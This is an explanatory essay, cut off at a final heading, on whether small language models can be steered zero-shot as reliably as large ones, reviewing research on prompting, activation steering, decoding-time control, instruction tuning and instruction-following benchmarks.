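# Can small language models be steered zero-shot as reliably as large ones?

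## What zero-shot steering is and what makes it reliable

Zero-shot steering means making a trained language model write with a chosen property, such as a topic, tone, format or source of facts, without training the model for that property. For example, a company might want its chatbot to answer customers with a question to keep the conversation going. The model can already write questions, but it is difficult to get one when the company wants it, in a reply that still fits what the customer said.

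The request comes from *Zero-Shot Controlled Generation with Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021) by Hazarika, Namazifar and Hakkani-Tür. They tried it on BART-base, which has about 140M parameters, partly because earlier results had indicated that small models were the harder case. Parameters are a model's learned weights, and their number is the usual measure of its size (M for million, B for billion).

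Small models matter because they fit on a phone, where private data can stay on the device and the program works offline (Li, Deshpande and colleagues, *Mobile AI Factory*, 2026). They also cost nothing per query, which is one of Oliveira's reasons for building an app around one (*Less Is More*, 2026). Flagship phones now run models of up to roughly 4B parameters (*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, 2026), so 4B is a sensible ceiling for "small", although older papers used the word for models of 100M to 1B.

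### How a language model writes

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the model has a fixed list of them, its vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A program draws one token from those probabilities and appends it, and the computation starts again on the longer text. The probability of a whole reply y to a request x is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

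p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Nearly all current models compute these probabilities with a transformer, a network built from a stack of similar layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe it as a running total. Each token starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer adds two more vectors to it:

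h (after the layer) = h (before the layer) + attention output + feed-forward output

The running total h is called the hidden state, or the residual stream. Attention moves information between positions in the text. It gives each earlier position a weight and adds a weighted mixture of the information from those positions to h. The feed-forward step works on each position separately. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the results. The parameters are the numbers in all these matrices.

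Training matters as well as size. A base model has only learned to predict text, so it may continue the sentence "Answer with a question" with another instruction of the same kind instead of following it. An instruction-tuned model has been further trained to do what a written request asks. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), An, Park and colleagues prompted two base models to rewrite texts at one of three reading levels. Llama 3.2 1B hit the right level 28.9% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B hit it 37.1%. Guessing would give about 33%.

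### Three places where the property can enter

Without steering, the program draws its reply from p(y | x). Hazarika and colleagues describe control as adding a condition c, the desired property, so that the program draws its reply from p(y | x, c) instead. In the running example, c is "the reply contains a question".

When a property is this easy to check, we can draw from p(y | x, c) exactly by sampling ordinary replies and discarding every one without a question mark. In one of the experiments by Hazarika and colleagues, the unsteered model asked a question in 56 of 200 replies on average. If every conversation had the same chance of producing a question, this method would need about 3.6 draws per usable reply. Some conversations would probably need far more, because the model rarely asks a question in them. Steering methods try to avoid these discarded draws, but they only approximate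 p(y | x, c).

The simplest place to put c is the prompt. The company writes "Answer with a question" before the customer's message, and attention carries information from those tokens to the positions where the model writes its reply. The model itself doesn't change, but the method depends on what it has already learned. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes zero-shot prompting as relying on instruction-following behavior.

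Another place is the hidden state. Activation steering adds a vector to it at a chosen layer while the model runs:

h' = h + αd

Here d is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. The usual recipe for d, which Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) follow in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, starts from pairs of texts with and without the property. One runs the model on both members of each pair, records the hidden states at one layer, subtracts, and averages:

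d = average of [ h(with the property) − h(without it) ]

Averaging is meant to cancel out topics and names while preserving "being a question." Later layers only add to the running total, so d is still present at the end, where the final matrix converts it into a shift of the logits (ignoring some rescaling along the way). But the later layers also compute their own contributions from the altered state, and those are much harder to predict. A vector meant to produce questions may well make the replies shorter or more hesitant too.

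The last place to steer is the next-token probabilities, which decoding-time control edits after the model has computed them and before a token is sampled. An and colleagues take the tokens that the model already rates as likely, pick out those most typical of the target kind of text, and add a constant δ to their logits. Adding δ to one token's logit multiplies its odds by e to the power δ. At δ = 1.5, the setting that worked best for reading level on their 8B base model, a single boosted token with a probability of 5% rises to about 19%. A stricter version sets some probabilities to zero, for instance to prevent the reply from ending before a question mark has appeared.

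Editing one token at a time can fail because a question usually starts with a word like "Do" or "What", long before the question mark. A rule that applies only to the end of the reply can produce "The weather is nice today?", which passes a check for a question mark but is still worded as a statement.

These entry points overlap. Heyman and Vandeputte argue in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) that prompting is a kind of activation steering whose effect varies from token to token, since an instruction in the prompt changes the later hidden states. The plain steering vector above uses the same α wherever it is applied, so it is less precise than an instruction, at least in a model that has learned to follow the instruction. Many authors, including Ostermann and colleagues, use "steering" only for changes to the hidden state and call prompting something else, which obscures the overlap. In the broader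 sense, steering covers any method that makes the property appear during generation.

### What a method needs besides the model

Where c enters does not settle how much work somebody has to do beforehand. Ordered by that work, from least to most, the methods look like this:

| What the method needs | For the question request | Where the property enters |
|---|---|---|
| A description only | "Answer with a question", or a rule that demands a question mark | Prompt or next-token probabilities |
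| Example texts to average or count | A set of questions, usually with some non-questions for contrast | Hidden state or next-token probabilities |
| A trained helper | A classifier that predicts whether a half-written reply will turn into a question | Hidden state or next-token probabilities |
| Training of the model itself | Many conversations in which the reply is a question | The weights |

In the strict sense, a zero-shot steering method needs only a description of the target property, but researchers also use the term for methods that need example texts. Hazarika and colleagues call their method zero-shot because it involves no training for the property. However, they built their control signal by averaging the encodings of example questions, so a user with only a description could not have run the experiment. Their model was BART-base fine-tuned on conversations, so it was neither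 a plain base model nor an instruction-tuned one. With 1,000 examples and two further adjustments to the model's internals, the number of replies containing a question rose from 58.2 to 83.4 out of 200. With ten examples, it reached 147.4.

A similar thing happens with function vectors, one of the methods that Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested in *Steering off Course*. The prompt is "zero-shot" because it contains no worked examples, but the vector is a compressed form of prompts that contain many.

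Some cases fall between the rows. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models of 2B and 9B parameters. Two of the methods use an auxiliary network that turns a written description into a change to the hidden state. The network needs only a description when it is used, but somebody had to train it first. One could say the same of instruction tuning, which is also training done in advance. Prompting an instruction-tuned model stays in the top row because nobody trained the model specifically for the property being steered, though that line is a bit blurry for properties as common as politeness or brevity.

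A small model steered by a description can still be getting help from a larger one. Yang and colleagues tested prompting with a fixed template and with steering text that a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote for each concept. On the 2B model with English requests, the template raised the concept's expression by 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the larger model's text raised it by 0.96. The larger model's text also kept the replies closer to the original request than the template did.

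These distinctions matter because comparing a small model under one kind of method with a large model under another mixes the effect of size with the effect of method. Li and colleagues had models sort user requests into 151 categories and scored them from 0 to 1. With no training for the task, a 360M model scored 0.114 and a 4B model 0.743. After fine-tuning, they scored 0.767 and 0.915. (The paper calls all its starting models "base models", meaning only that fine-tuning starts from them.) The small model gained far more from fine-tuning than the large one did, and ended up scoring slightly higher than the 4B model had without it. Sorting requests is not steering, but the same problem applies to comparisons of steering.

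### Four parts of reliability

Ostermann and colleagues call a method reliable if its behavior stays stable under repeated trials, changes in the input and shifts in operating conditions. They treat spillover into unrelated behavior separately, as "specificity". Someone who depends on the steered output can't easily separate the two, so it makes sense to count both. That means measuring how often steering succeeds, how evenly it works across requests, over what range of strengths it works, and how much it damages the rest of the output.

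The success rate is the share of outputs that show the property, and it means little without the unsteered rate for comparison. The 147.4 questions in 200 replies are a success rate of 74%, up from 28% without steering. A friendly chat model may already express positive sentiment so often that even a perfect method could raise the rate only slightly.

Evenness is about which requests succeed, and an average can hide this. Tan and colleagues applied steering vectors to instruction-tuned models of 7B and 14B parameters on 40 datasets and looked at each input separately. On several datasets, the vector pushed almost half of the inputs in the wrong direction.

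For any method with a strength parameter such as α or δ, the range of values that work matters. If the strength is too low, steering has no effect, and if it is too high, the text gets worse. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that in practice people find the value by ad hoc tuning. This is tolerable when a wide range of values works. If the range is narrow or shifts between requests, a value tuned on one set of conversations may fail on the next. Prompting has no such parameter, which avoids the tuning problem but also removes the option of increasing the strength slightly.

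Damage is anything else that steering makes worse. A model that answers every customer with "What do you think?" would be useless despite a success rate of 100%. To catch such failures, Yang and colleagues grade each reply from 0 to 2 on the property, relevance to the request and fluency, then take the harmonic mean of the three grades. "What do you think?" might get 2, 0 and 2, which gives a combined score of 0 because any zero makes the whole score zero. A reply with grades 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5. They also test whether steering has hurt the model's mathematics, knowledge or refusal of harmful requests, since a short reply to a customer would not reveal that damage.

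Of the four, evenness is probably the easiest to overlook, because two models with the same success rate can differ greatly in how reliable a system built on them can be. For example, a steady model might ask a question 8 times in 10 whatever the customer says, while a patchy model always asks one on 8 requests out of 10 and never on the other 2. Both succeed in 80% of outputs. If a checker looks for a question mark and allows up to three tries, the steady model fails only when all three tries fail, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, so its success rate rises to 99.2%. The patchy model stays at 80%, because every try fails on the other 2 requests. It also needs more tries per request, 1.4 on average against 1.24.

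Real models will fall somewhere in between. If half of the requests succeed 95% of the time and the other half 65%, the average is again 80%, and three tries raise it to about 97.9%. For a given average, differences between requests can only lower the success rate after retries. The calculation assumes that each try is a fresh random draw. If a program always takes the most probable token, it gets the same reply every time, so retrying doesn't help even the steady model.

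The patchy model can still be useful if its failures are predictable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats predictability as a separate dimension of reliability and prefers a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. If the company can tell in advance which two requests in ten will fail, it can send those to a larger model or to a person instead. An overall success rate of 80% doesn't show which requests those are.

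Some properties are also harder to check than others. Code can easily detect a question mark, but checking whether text "sounds friendly" requires a judge, usually another model, which makes its own errors. Oliveira worked with easily checked properties when he used instruction-tuned models of 0.6B and 2.6B parameters in a word-guessing game for phones. In his first design, the model produced entire puzzles, but it kept breaking the required format and choosing words of the wrong length. In the final version, the model writes three short hints about a word from a prepared list. Code checks the hints and, if they fail, asks the model again with a note on what went wrong. If the retries also fail, the game uses hints that don't require a model.

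## The case that zero-shot control needs a large model

In 2021, the idea that small models are hard to control zero-shot was familiar enough for researchers to mention it in passing. Hazarika and colleagues gave it as one reason for choosing BART-base, along with the model's lower computing requirements. They extended the idea to few-shot abilities, meaning what a model can do when its prompt contains a few worked examples and its weights stay unchanged. Their conclusion makes the point more strongly, treating it as known that prompting fails to control models that are "not enormous in size". They say prompting works very well for GPT-3 but not necessarily for GPT-2.

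Hazarika and colleagues cite Schick and Schütze's *It's Not Just Size That Matters* (2020) for both statements, but its subtitle, "Small Language Models Are Also Few-Shot Learners", is nearly the opposite of what they cite it for. The paper also contains no experiment on controlled writing. In their survey of earlier work, Hazarika and colleagues write that they know of no study that used prompts to control generated text zero-shot, so the claim was an inference from other tasks.

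The inference was still reasonable, and there is a better case for it than the one in the citation. A model steered by description has to use the prompt, recognize which texts fit the description, and give the description priority over its default behavior. In experiments from 2020 to 2023, larger models generally did better at all three. The claim rested on these results, but most of them come from base models that have long been superseded, and they don't show how well a 4B model trained today follows a prompt.

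### GPT-3 at eight sizes

Schick and Schütze took their evidence about size from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) by Brown, Mann and colleagues, which introduced GPT-3. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125M to 175B parameters. All eight were base models with the same basic design, and each was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. Little except size differs between them, so comparing them isolates the effect of size unusually well.

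One of the tests was SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks. They include answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, deciding whether one statement follows from another, and picking the likelier cause of an event. These are the average scores out of 100, with no examples in the prompt and with 32 examples per task:

| GPT-3 base model | No examples | 32 examples | Difference |
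|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 40.6 | 50.1 | 9.5 |
| 350M | 47.4 | 56.2 | 8.8 |
| 760M | 46.8 | 56.8 | 10.0 |
| 1.3B | 49.6 | 60.0 | 10.4 |
| 2.7B | 50.1 | 64.3 | 14.2 |
| 6.7B | 52.3 | 63.6 | 11.3 |
| 13B | 54.4 | 66.9 | 12.5 |
| 175B | 58.2 | 73.2 | 15.0 |

For every tenfold increase in size, the score rises by about 7 points with examples and by 5 to 6 without them. The difference between the two columns also grows, although not at every step. Brown and colleagues found the same pattern in an aggregate of 42 benchmarks and suggested that larger models are better at learning from the prompt. They also warned against treating that aggregate as a rigorous measure.

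The zero-shot averages are a little too low because every model scored 0 on one of the eight tasks, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Guessing would score 50 on that task, which would add 6.25 points to each zero-shot average. With that correction, the difference would still grow with model size, from about 3 points at 125M to about 9 points at 175B.

GPT-3's scores without examples in the prompt are more relevant to zero-shot steering, and they rise fairly slowly with model size. The 13B model is 37 times larger than the 350M model and scores 7 points higher. The claim that GPT-3 showed prompting needs size better fits the results for prompts with examples, where the gains from size are more striking.

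Another result in the same paper is closer to steering. In the LAMBADA test, a model has to predict the last word of a passage. A base model has no indication that the passage must end there, so it gives some probability to words that would continue the sentence. Brown and colleagues therefore rewrote the test as a fill-in-the-blank exercise, with examples in which exactly one word fills the blank. In effect, the prompt specified a property of the output, a one-word ending. The accuracy of the largest model (175B) rose from 76.2% to 86.4%, while that of the smallest (125M) fell from 42.7% to 22.0%.

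Of the sizes in between, the 1.3B model lost about 7 points, but the 2.7B model gained 11, slightly more than the 175B model. The 2.7B model, which would fit on a current phone, was therefore large enough for this test.

The paper also tested how convincingly several sizes of GPT-3 could write news. Given a title, a subtitle and three earlier articles as examples, each model wrote articles of about 200 words, and around 80 people per model judged whether a human or a machine had written them. The judges were right less often as the models got larger, from 76% of the time for the 125M model to 62% for the 1.3B model, 60% for the 6.7B model and 52% for the 175B model, where guessing gives 50%. The experiment doesn't measure control, since nobody checked whether the articles had the properties that the prompt asked for.

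The prompts included example articles because, without them, GPT-3 often continued the opening sentence of a news story as if it were a tweet, adding replies and follow-up tweets. Size may have helped with zero-shot prompting, but it didn't make it reliable, even for a very large base model.

### A 223M model that matched GPT-3

Schick and Schütze agreed that prompting with examples needs a very large model to work well, but argued that the examples can be used differently. They used them to train ALBERT, a 223M-parameter base model that fills gaps in a text, with a method called pattern-exploiting training.

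The method turns each task into a sentence with a gap. To classify a restaurant review, for example, one appends "It was ___" and compares the probabilities of "great" and "terrible". Training on the 32 labeled examples then adjusts the weights to make the right word more probable. Because some wordings work much better than others, Schick and Schütze trained three models for each of several wordings. They used these models together to label up to 20,000 unlabeled examples per task, then trained one final model on those labels.

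That final model averaged 74.1 on SuperGLUE. The 175B GPT-3, which is 785 times as large, averaged 73.2 with 32 examples in its prompt. The 350M GPT-3, which is closer to ALBERT in size, averaged only 56.2. On the benchmark's separate test set, ALBERT scored 74.0 and the 175B GPT-3 scored 71.8.

Training accounted for most of the difference on tasks that involve comparing statements or answering questions about a passage. On three of these tasks, the same ALBERT model averaged 38.5 without labeled examples and 66.6 after training. Averaged the same way, GPT-3's scores on those three tasks with no examples in the prompt are about 38 at 350M parameters and 53 at 175B.

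A further test used one model, XLNet, and varied only whether it saw the examples in its prompt or was trained on them. XLNet's largest public version has about 340M parameters. On an entailment task, it was right 56.3% of the time with 32 examples in the prompt and 88.7% of the time after pattern-exploiting training on 32 examples. Prompting seems to have left much of the model's ability unused.

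Small models didn't always do badly without training. On the three remaining tasks where the paper compares untrained and trained ALBERT, including choosing causes and working out what a pronoun refers to, the untrained model averaged 72.5 and the trained one 87.1. The untrained score is close to that of a 760M GPT-3 without examples.

The citation supports the claim that small models did poorly on many tasks when people only prompted them, but not that they can't do those tasks. Models that fail when prompted might still be steered in other ways, such as the changes to attention and hidden states that Hazarika and colleagues went on to try.

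However, the counter-result doesn't show that small models can be steered zero-shot, because it depends on training the model separately for every task, the most demanding method in the previous section's table. It also depends on the type of model. In a comparison that skipped the final labeling step, ALBERT scored 71.8 on three tasks and GPT-2, with 345M parameters, scored 52.0. The 350M GPT-3 gets about 44 on the same tasks with examples in its prompt. GPT-2 and GPT-3 both write from left to right, as most chatbots do, so for this kind of model the gain from training looks more like 8 points than 18. Schick and Schütze suspect that reading in only one direction makes it harder to compare two statements, but they note that GPT-2 also had different pretraining data.

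Most importantly, the tasks are classification and question answering, mostly with a short list of possible answers. Choosing "great" over "terrible" is much easier than writing a whole review that stays positive and relevant. Schick and Schütze left generative tasks to future work. Neither the GPT-3 scores nor the 223M result establishes how well small models follow requests about the text they write. Researchers have proposed two reasons why size might matter for this.

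### Recognizing the described property

If a model can't tell which texts contain threats, asking it to avoid threats probably won't work. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, tested this kind of recognition in base models. They gave the model a text followed by a question such as "Does the above text contain a threat?" and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word:

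p(property | text) = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

They did this for six properties, including threats, profanity and sexually explicit language. For each one, they used the 10,000 sentences that the Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, had rated most likely to have the property and the 10,000 it had rated least likely. Most of these should have been easy, but GPT-2 with 117M parameters did no better than chance on any of the six properties. GPT-2 with 1.5B parameters was right 72.7% of the time on average, and T5 with 11B was right 87.3% of the time.

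The comparison among GPT-2 models is better evidence for a size effect than T5's lead over GPT-2, because T5 also has a different design and different training data. The reference labels are also imperfect, since the scorer's toxicity ratings had a correlation of only 0.65 with human ratings in earlier work.

The test also measures how well a base model handles a quiz, not only whether it recognizes the property, and the results depended heavily on the quiz's wording. Removing the words "Question:" and "Answer:" made almost all the models much worse. The smaller models were at chance when the question asked about "toxic language", but they improved when Schick and colleagues replaced their standard definition of toxicity with another one. A small model may therefore have learned more about a property than its answers suggest. The test wasn't purely zero-shot, because the researchers used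 2,000 labeled examples to choose the cutoff between "has it" and "doesn't have it".

Another result in the same paper suggests that a large model may not be necessary. Schick and colleagues placed a description of an unwanted property before the text, identified which words became more probable, and lowered those words' probabilities, rather than asking the model to judge the text. They tested this on BERT, a gap-filling base model, using pairs of sentences in which one is more stereotyped than the other. An unbiased model would score the stereotyped sentence higher in 50% of pairs. The correction lowered the rate from 60.5% to 56.8% for the 110M version and from 59.7% to 56.4% for the 336M version, so the smaller model benefited just as much.

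RoBERTa, a related base model with 355M parameters, improved from 65.5% to 58.8%. Schick and colleagues think it may have gained more because its training data contained more biased text, which would have helped it learn what the descriptions refer to. If so, training data matters as well as size. The range from 110M to 336M is narrow, though, and the models only scored finished sentences.

A description had some effect on a 110M model, even though a 117M model couldn't answer questions about similar descriptions. The models and tasks differ, so the contrast proves little by itself. But it makes it less convincing to argue that a model can't be steered by a description because it can't answer questions about it. A method that reads the model's probabilities directly may not need the model to have that ability.

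### Overriding what pretraining taught

A model can recognize a property and still fail to produce it because training has made a different response too likely. For example, a model trained on many conversations in which "Thanks!" is followed by "You're welcome!" may keep giving that reply even when the prompt asks for a question.

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied such conflicts in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* by giving models deliberately wrong examples. In the film-review task, for instance, the prompt contained 16 positive reviews labelled "negative" and 16 negative reviews labelled "positive", followed by a new review to label. The researchers scored the answer against the true label, so accuracy should stay above 50% if a model relies on its pretraining and fall below 50% if it follows the examples.

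Across six two-way tasks, the small models hardly changed their answers and often stayed above chance even when all the labels were swapped. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with swapped ones. OpenAI hasn't published the model's size. Among the base versions of Google's PaLM (8B, 62B and 540B parameters), the lowest accuracy with swapped labels was 31%. Lu and colleagues concluded that the ability to override pretraining comes with scale.

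The PaLM comparison is good evidence for this, since the three models had the same data and training procedure. The other results fit less well. With swapped labels, the accuracy of GPT-3 base models from 350M to 175B fell no further than chance, which means the models got worse at the task but didn't reverse their answers. Lu and colleagues counted all of them as "small" because they behaved like the small models, even though a 175B model is large by any ordinary standard. That makes the claim partly circular.

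Instruction-tuned versions of PaLM, with up to 540B parameters, did no better than the GPT-3 models at reversing their answers. A high parameter count alone therefore can't explain why text-davinci-002 did better than these models.

Lu and colleagues also removed the conflict by replacing the labels with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", so the model had to work out from the examples what each word stood for. The model size needed to do this varied by task. On one entailment task, PaLM was near chance at 8B and 62B and well above it at 540B. On hate-speech detection, the improvement came between 8B and 62B. On several other tasks, including film reviews, even small models beat chance with few examples.

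Researchers are still studying why small models keep to the ordinary meanings of labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) compares the answers a model gives from instructions alone with those it gives after correct or systematically wrong examples. It swaps "positive" and "negative" and also rotates the three labels of an entailment task. This setup separates the model's existing tendencies from the effect of the examples.

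How much of this carries over to steering depends on the request. With flipped labels, a model has to use words against their meaning, which is about as strong a conflict as one can create. Getting a chatbot to ask a question creates a much milder conflict. The unsteered BART-base model already asked a question in 28% of its replies, so steering only had to make a familiar behavior more common. A closer match would be a company's chatbot that has to quote prices from a new list in the prompt after learning the old prices in pretraining. A small model might well quote the old prices, but the flipped-label experiments used examples and classification, so we can't estimate how often from them.

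### Did the ability appear suddenly?

The claim that zero-shot control needs a large model suggests that models below some threshold size lack the ability. This is a stronger claim than saying that control improves gradually with size. If the improvement were gradual, small models would be somewhat worse at it, and better methods could perhaps make up the difference.

Wei, Tay and colleagues gave this idea its best-known form in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that one couldn't have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Lu and colleagues also called the ability to override pretraining emergent.

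For example, the 175B GPT-3 model's skill at arithmetic would have been hard to predict from the models up to 13B. With worked examples in the prompt, the 13B model solved two-digit additions and subtractions only about half the time, while the 175B model got 100% of the additions and 98.9% of the subtractions right. On three-digit additions, accuracy rose from less than 10% with the 13B model to 80.2% with the 175B model.

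Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo objected in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that such jumps often come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a correct answer is p⁵:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all five right |
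|---|---|
| 60% | 8% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 99% | 95% |

The left column could improve smoothly with size while the right column stays low and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit on arithmetic, by counting how many tokens would have to change to correct an answer, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only if the correct option has the highest probability. With larger test sets, small models that had seemed to score zero on arithmetic were occasionally right.

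The flipped-label results could contain a similar effect, even though each answer is only one label. If a model always gives the more probable label, lowering the probability of "positive" from 90% to 55% doesn't change its answer, but lowering it to 45% does. Small models may therefore have responded to the swapped examples without it showing in their accuracy. Checking this would require the label probabilities.

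The objection undermines the inference that a small model lacks an ability because it scores near zero. Larger models still have an advantage, though. They did better even under the smoother scoring rules, and the SuperGLUE averages rose with size without any dramatic jump in the first place.

For someone who depends on the output, the strict scoring rule may still be the right one. If a reply has to follow a format in 20 places, a program that reads it may reject it after a single mistake. A model that gets each place right 95% of the time produces a usable reply only 36% of the time, assuming the mistakes are independent. At 99%, the figure is 82%. The user would see a sudden improvement, although accuracy at each place rose by only 4 percentage points. That gain could come from a larger model, or equally from better training or a program that blocks wrong tokens.

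## The case that training matters more than size

The GPT-3 base models were not trained to follow instructions. They learned whatever they could do without examples in the prompt from ordinary text. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) suspected that such text contains many accidental training examples, since many websites list trivia questions with their answers. If they are right, size may have been a substitute for deliberate training. A very large model learns something even from rare, accidental examples, and a small one might learn as much from examples prepared for it.

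Instruction tuning trains a model to follow requests. Researchers take existing datasets, turn each item into a written request with a correct answer, and train a base model to give that answer. They then test the model on kinds of task left out of the training, because it could do well on the trained tasks without having learned to follow requests.

### Why instruction tuning first seemed to need a large model

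In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) trained left-to-right base models of five sizes on about 40 tasks. They then tested each model on three kinds of task it hadn't seen: entailment, answering questions from memory, and commonsense reasoning. The training clearly helped the 68B and 137B models but lowered the scores of the 422M, 2B and 8B models. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning the 40 tasks had used up the small models' capacity, leaving none for learning to follow instructions in general.

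A month later, Sanh and colleagues reported the opposite. They instruction-tuned 3B and 11B parameter versions of T5, a model with one part that processes the whole request and another that generates the answer. Both versions then did better on unseen tasks. The tuned 11B version, called T0, matched or beat the 175B GPT-3 base model on 9 of 11 datasets, with no examples in the prompt.

Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, then tested smaller models. They trained five sizes of T5 on between 8 and more than 1,800 tasks and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that wasn't in the training data. Only the smallest model, with about 80M parameters, stopped improving before they had added all the tasks. The next smallest, with about 250M, was still improving. The capacity explanation doesn't easily explain this, because the 250M model is about a thirtieth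 the size of the 8B model that got worse, and it trained on more than 40 times as many tasks.

Sanh and colleagues offered two other explanations for the conflict but tested neither. T5's pretraining included filling gaps in text, which often gives better results than only predicting the next token. Their requests were also more varied, because 36 people wrote them, with instructions that encouraged creative wording. One request was written as if by a website administrator who wanted to know whether two posted questions could be merged.

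The choice of instruction data certainly matters. Longpre and colleagues trained the same 3B T5 model on four public collections and got these zero-shot scores on MMLU, where guessing gives 25:

| Instruction data for the 3B model | MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Super-Natural Instructions | 35.6 |
| The 2021 data from Wei and colleagues | 41.4 |
| The collection behind T0 | 46.1 |
| Flan 2022 | 50.3 |

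The best and worst collections are almost 15 points apart at the same model size. With the best one, the 3B model did slightly better than OPT-IML-Max, a 175B instruction-tuned model from 2022 that scored 49.1. One useful ingredient was reversed tasks, such as giving the model an answer and asking for a suitable question. When Longpre and colleagues removed these tasks, the score fell from 50.3 to 41.7.

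The tests may also have caused part of the original failure. Many commonsense tasks only require finishing a sentence, which a base model does anyway, so a written instruction adds little and can lower accuracy. On one such dataset, T0's accuracy rose from 33.7% to 57.9% when Sanh and colleagues removed the instructions from the prompt. One of the three task groups in Wei and colleagues' size comparison consisted of such tasks, which would have made any tuned model look worse.

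Instruction tuning can also make a model's results depend less on how a prompt is worded. When Sanh and colleagues trained with several wordings per dataset instead of one, the typical score rose on 8 of 11 datasets and the spread between wordings shrank on 7. GPT-3 was much more sensitive to wording. On one entailment task, it scored 58.8% with one prompt but a median of 53% with nine others, barely better than guessing. A user who writes only one instruction can't know in advance whether it will work well.

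### Pretraining on simpler text

The argument about training also applies to pretraining. In *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models*, Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues (2024) asked whether small base models do badly at zero-shot tasks because ordinary language is too varied for them. They filtered a large collection of web pages and books, keeping passages made almost entirely of 21,036 words that occur in speech to children. They then trained two base models, with 100M and 165M parameters, on the resulting 22 billion tokens.

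They then ran eight zero-shot tests, such as judging sentiment and picking the likelier cause of an event. Each test came in its standard form and in a filtered form, which kept only the items within the children's vocabulary. These are the average accuracies:

| Base model | Standard tests | Simple-vocabulary tests |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified text, 100M | 56% | 59% |
| Simplified text, 165M | 56% | 64% |
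| Pythia 160M | 57% | 54% |
| Pythia 1B | 61% | 62% |
| OPT 125M | 58% | 56% |
| OPT 1.3B | 66% | 67% |
| Guessing | 45% | 45% |

The 165M model did better on simple language than Pythia 1B, an ordinary base model six times its size, but it had no advantage over ordinary models of its own size on standard language.

Even the first result depends heavily on one entailment test, where the 165M model went from 56% to 79% once the vocabulary was restricted. The 350M OPT model improved by a similar amount on that test without any special training, so the filtered version may contain few items or unusually easy ones. Without that test, the 165M model averages 62% and Pythia 1B averages 63%. The 165M model is still clearly ahead of Pythia 160M, which averages 55%.

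This suggests that a small base model can be good at a narrow kind of language. It might suit an app that writes simple stories, but a company can't limit its customers to a vocabulary of 21,036 words. In all eight tests, the model also only chooses between given answers, so the results don't show how well it would write what a user asks for.

### Instructions that a program can check

Two newer tests, IFEval and IFBench, come much closer to measuring steering, because they check whether a model's own text has the properties a prompt asks for. IFEval has about 540 prompts and 25 types of instruction, covering areas such as length, format and required words, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026). A short program checks each type.

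Suppose the prompt asks for a message to a customer whose parcel is late, in fewer than 60 words and without commas. The program counts the words and looks for commas. Prompt-level accuracy gives credit only if the message passes both checks, while instruction-level accuracy counts each check separately. If the model begins with "Sure, here's the message:", the comma in that line makes it fail the strict version of the test. A looser version also runs the checks with the first or last line removed, so the message itself could still pass.

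Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, built IFBench because they thought IFEval had become too easy to train for. Models with as few as 2B parameters were scoring above 80%, and developers commonly generated training data for instruction following, in at least one case from IFEval's own list of instruction types. IFBench has 300 prompts and 58 new types of instruction. One type asks for two statements for every question, so a reply with four statements and two questions passes even if it is off topic, because the checking program doesn't judge quality. *LIFT* (2026) also classes IFBench's requirements as applying to the whole reply, which excludes requests like "put a question in the last paragraph only".

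At the time, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two of the leading large models, scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues then showed that training can substantially raise a model's scores without changing its size. They had an instruction-tuned 8B model answer prompts whose instructions a program could check, and rewarded the replies that passed. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2. On IFBench, which uses instruction types they had kept out of the training, its score rose from 25.5 to 44.6.

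The training also lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, which compares general answers to user requests, from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe that may not use any word twice. Models with this training tended to follow the rule at the expense of the recipe. A model can therefore score well on either test and still give useless steered replies.

### How scores change with size

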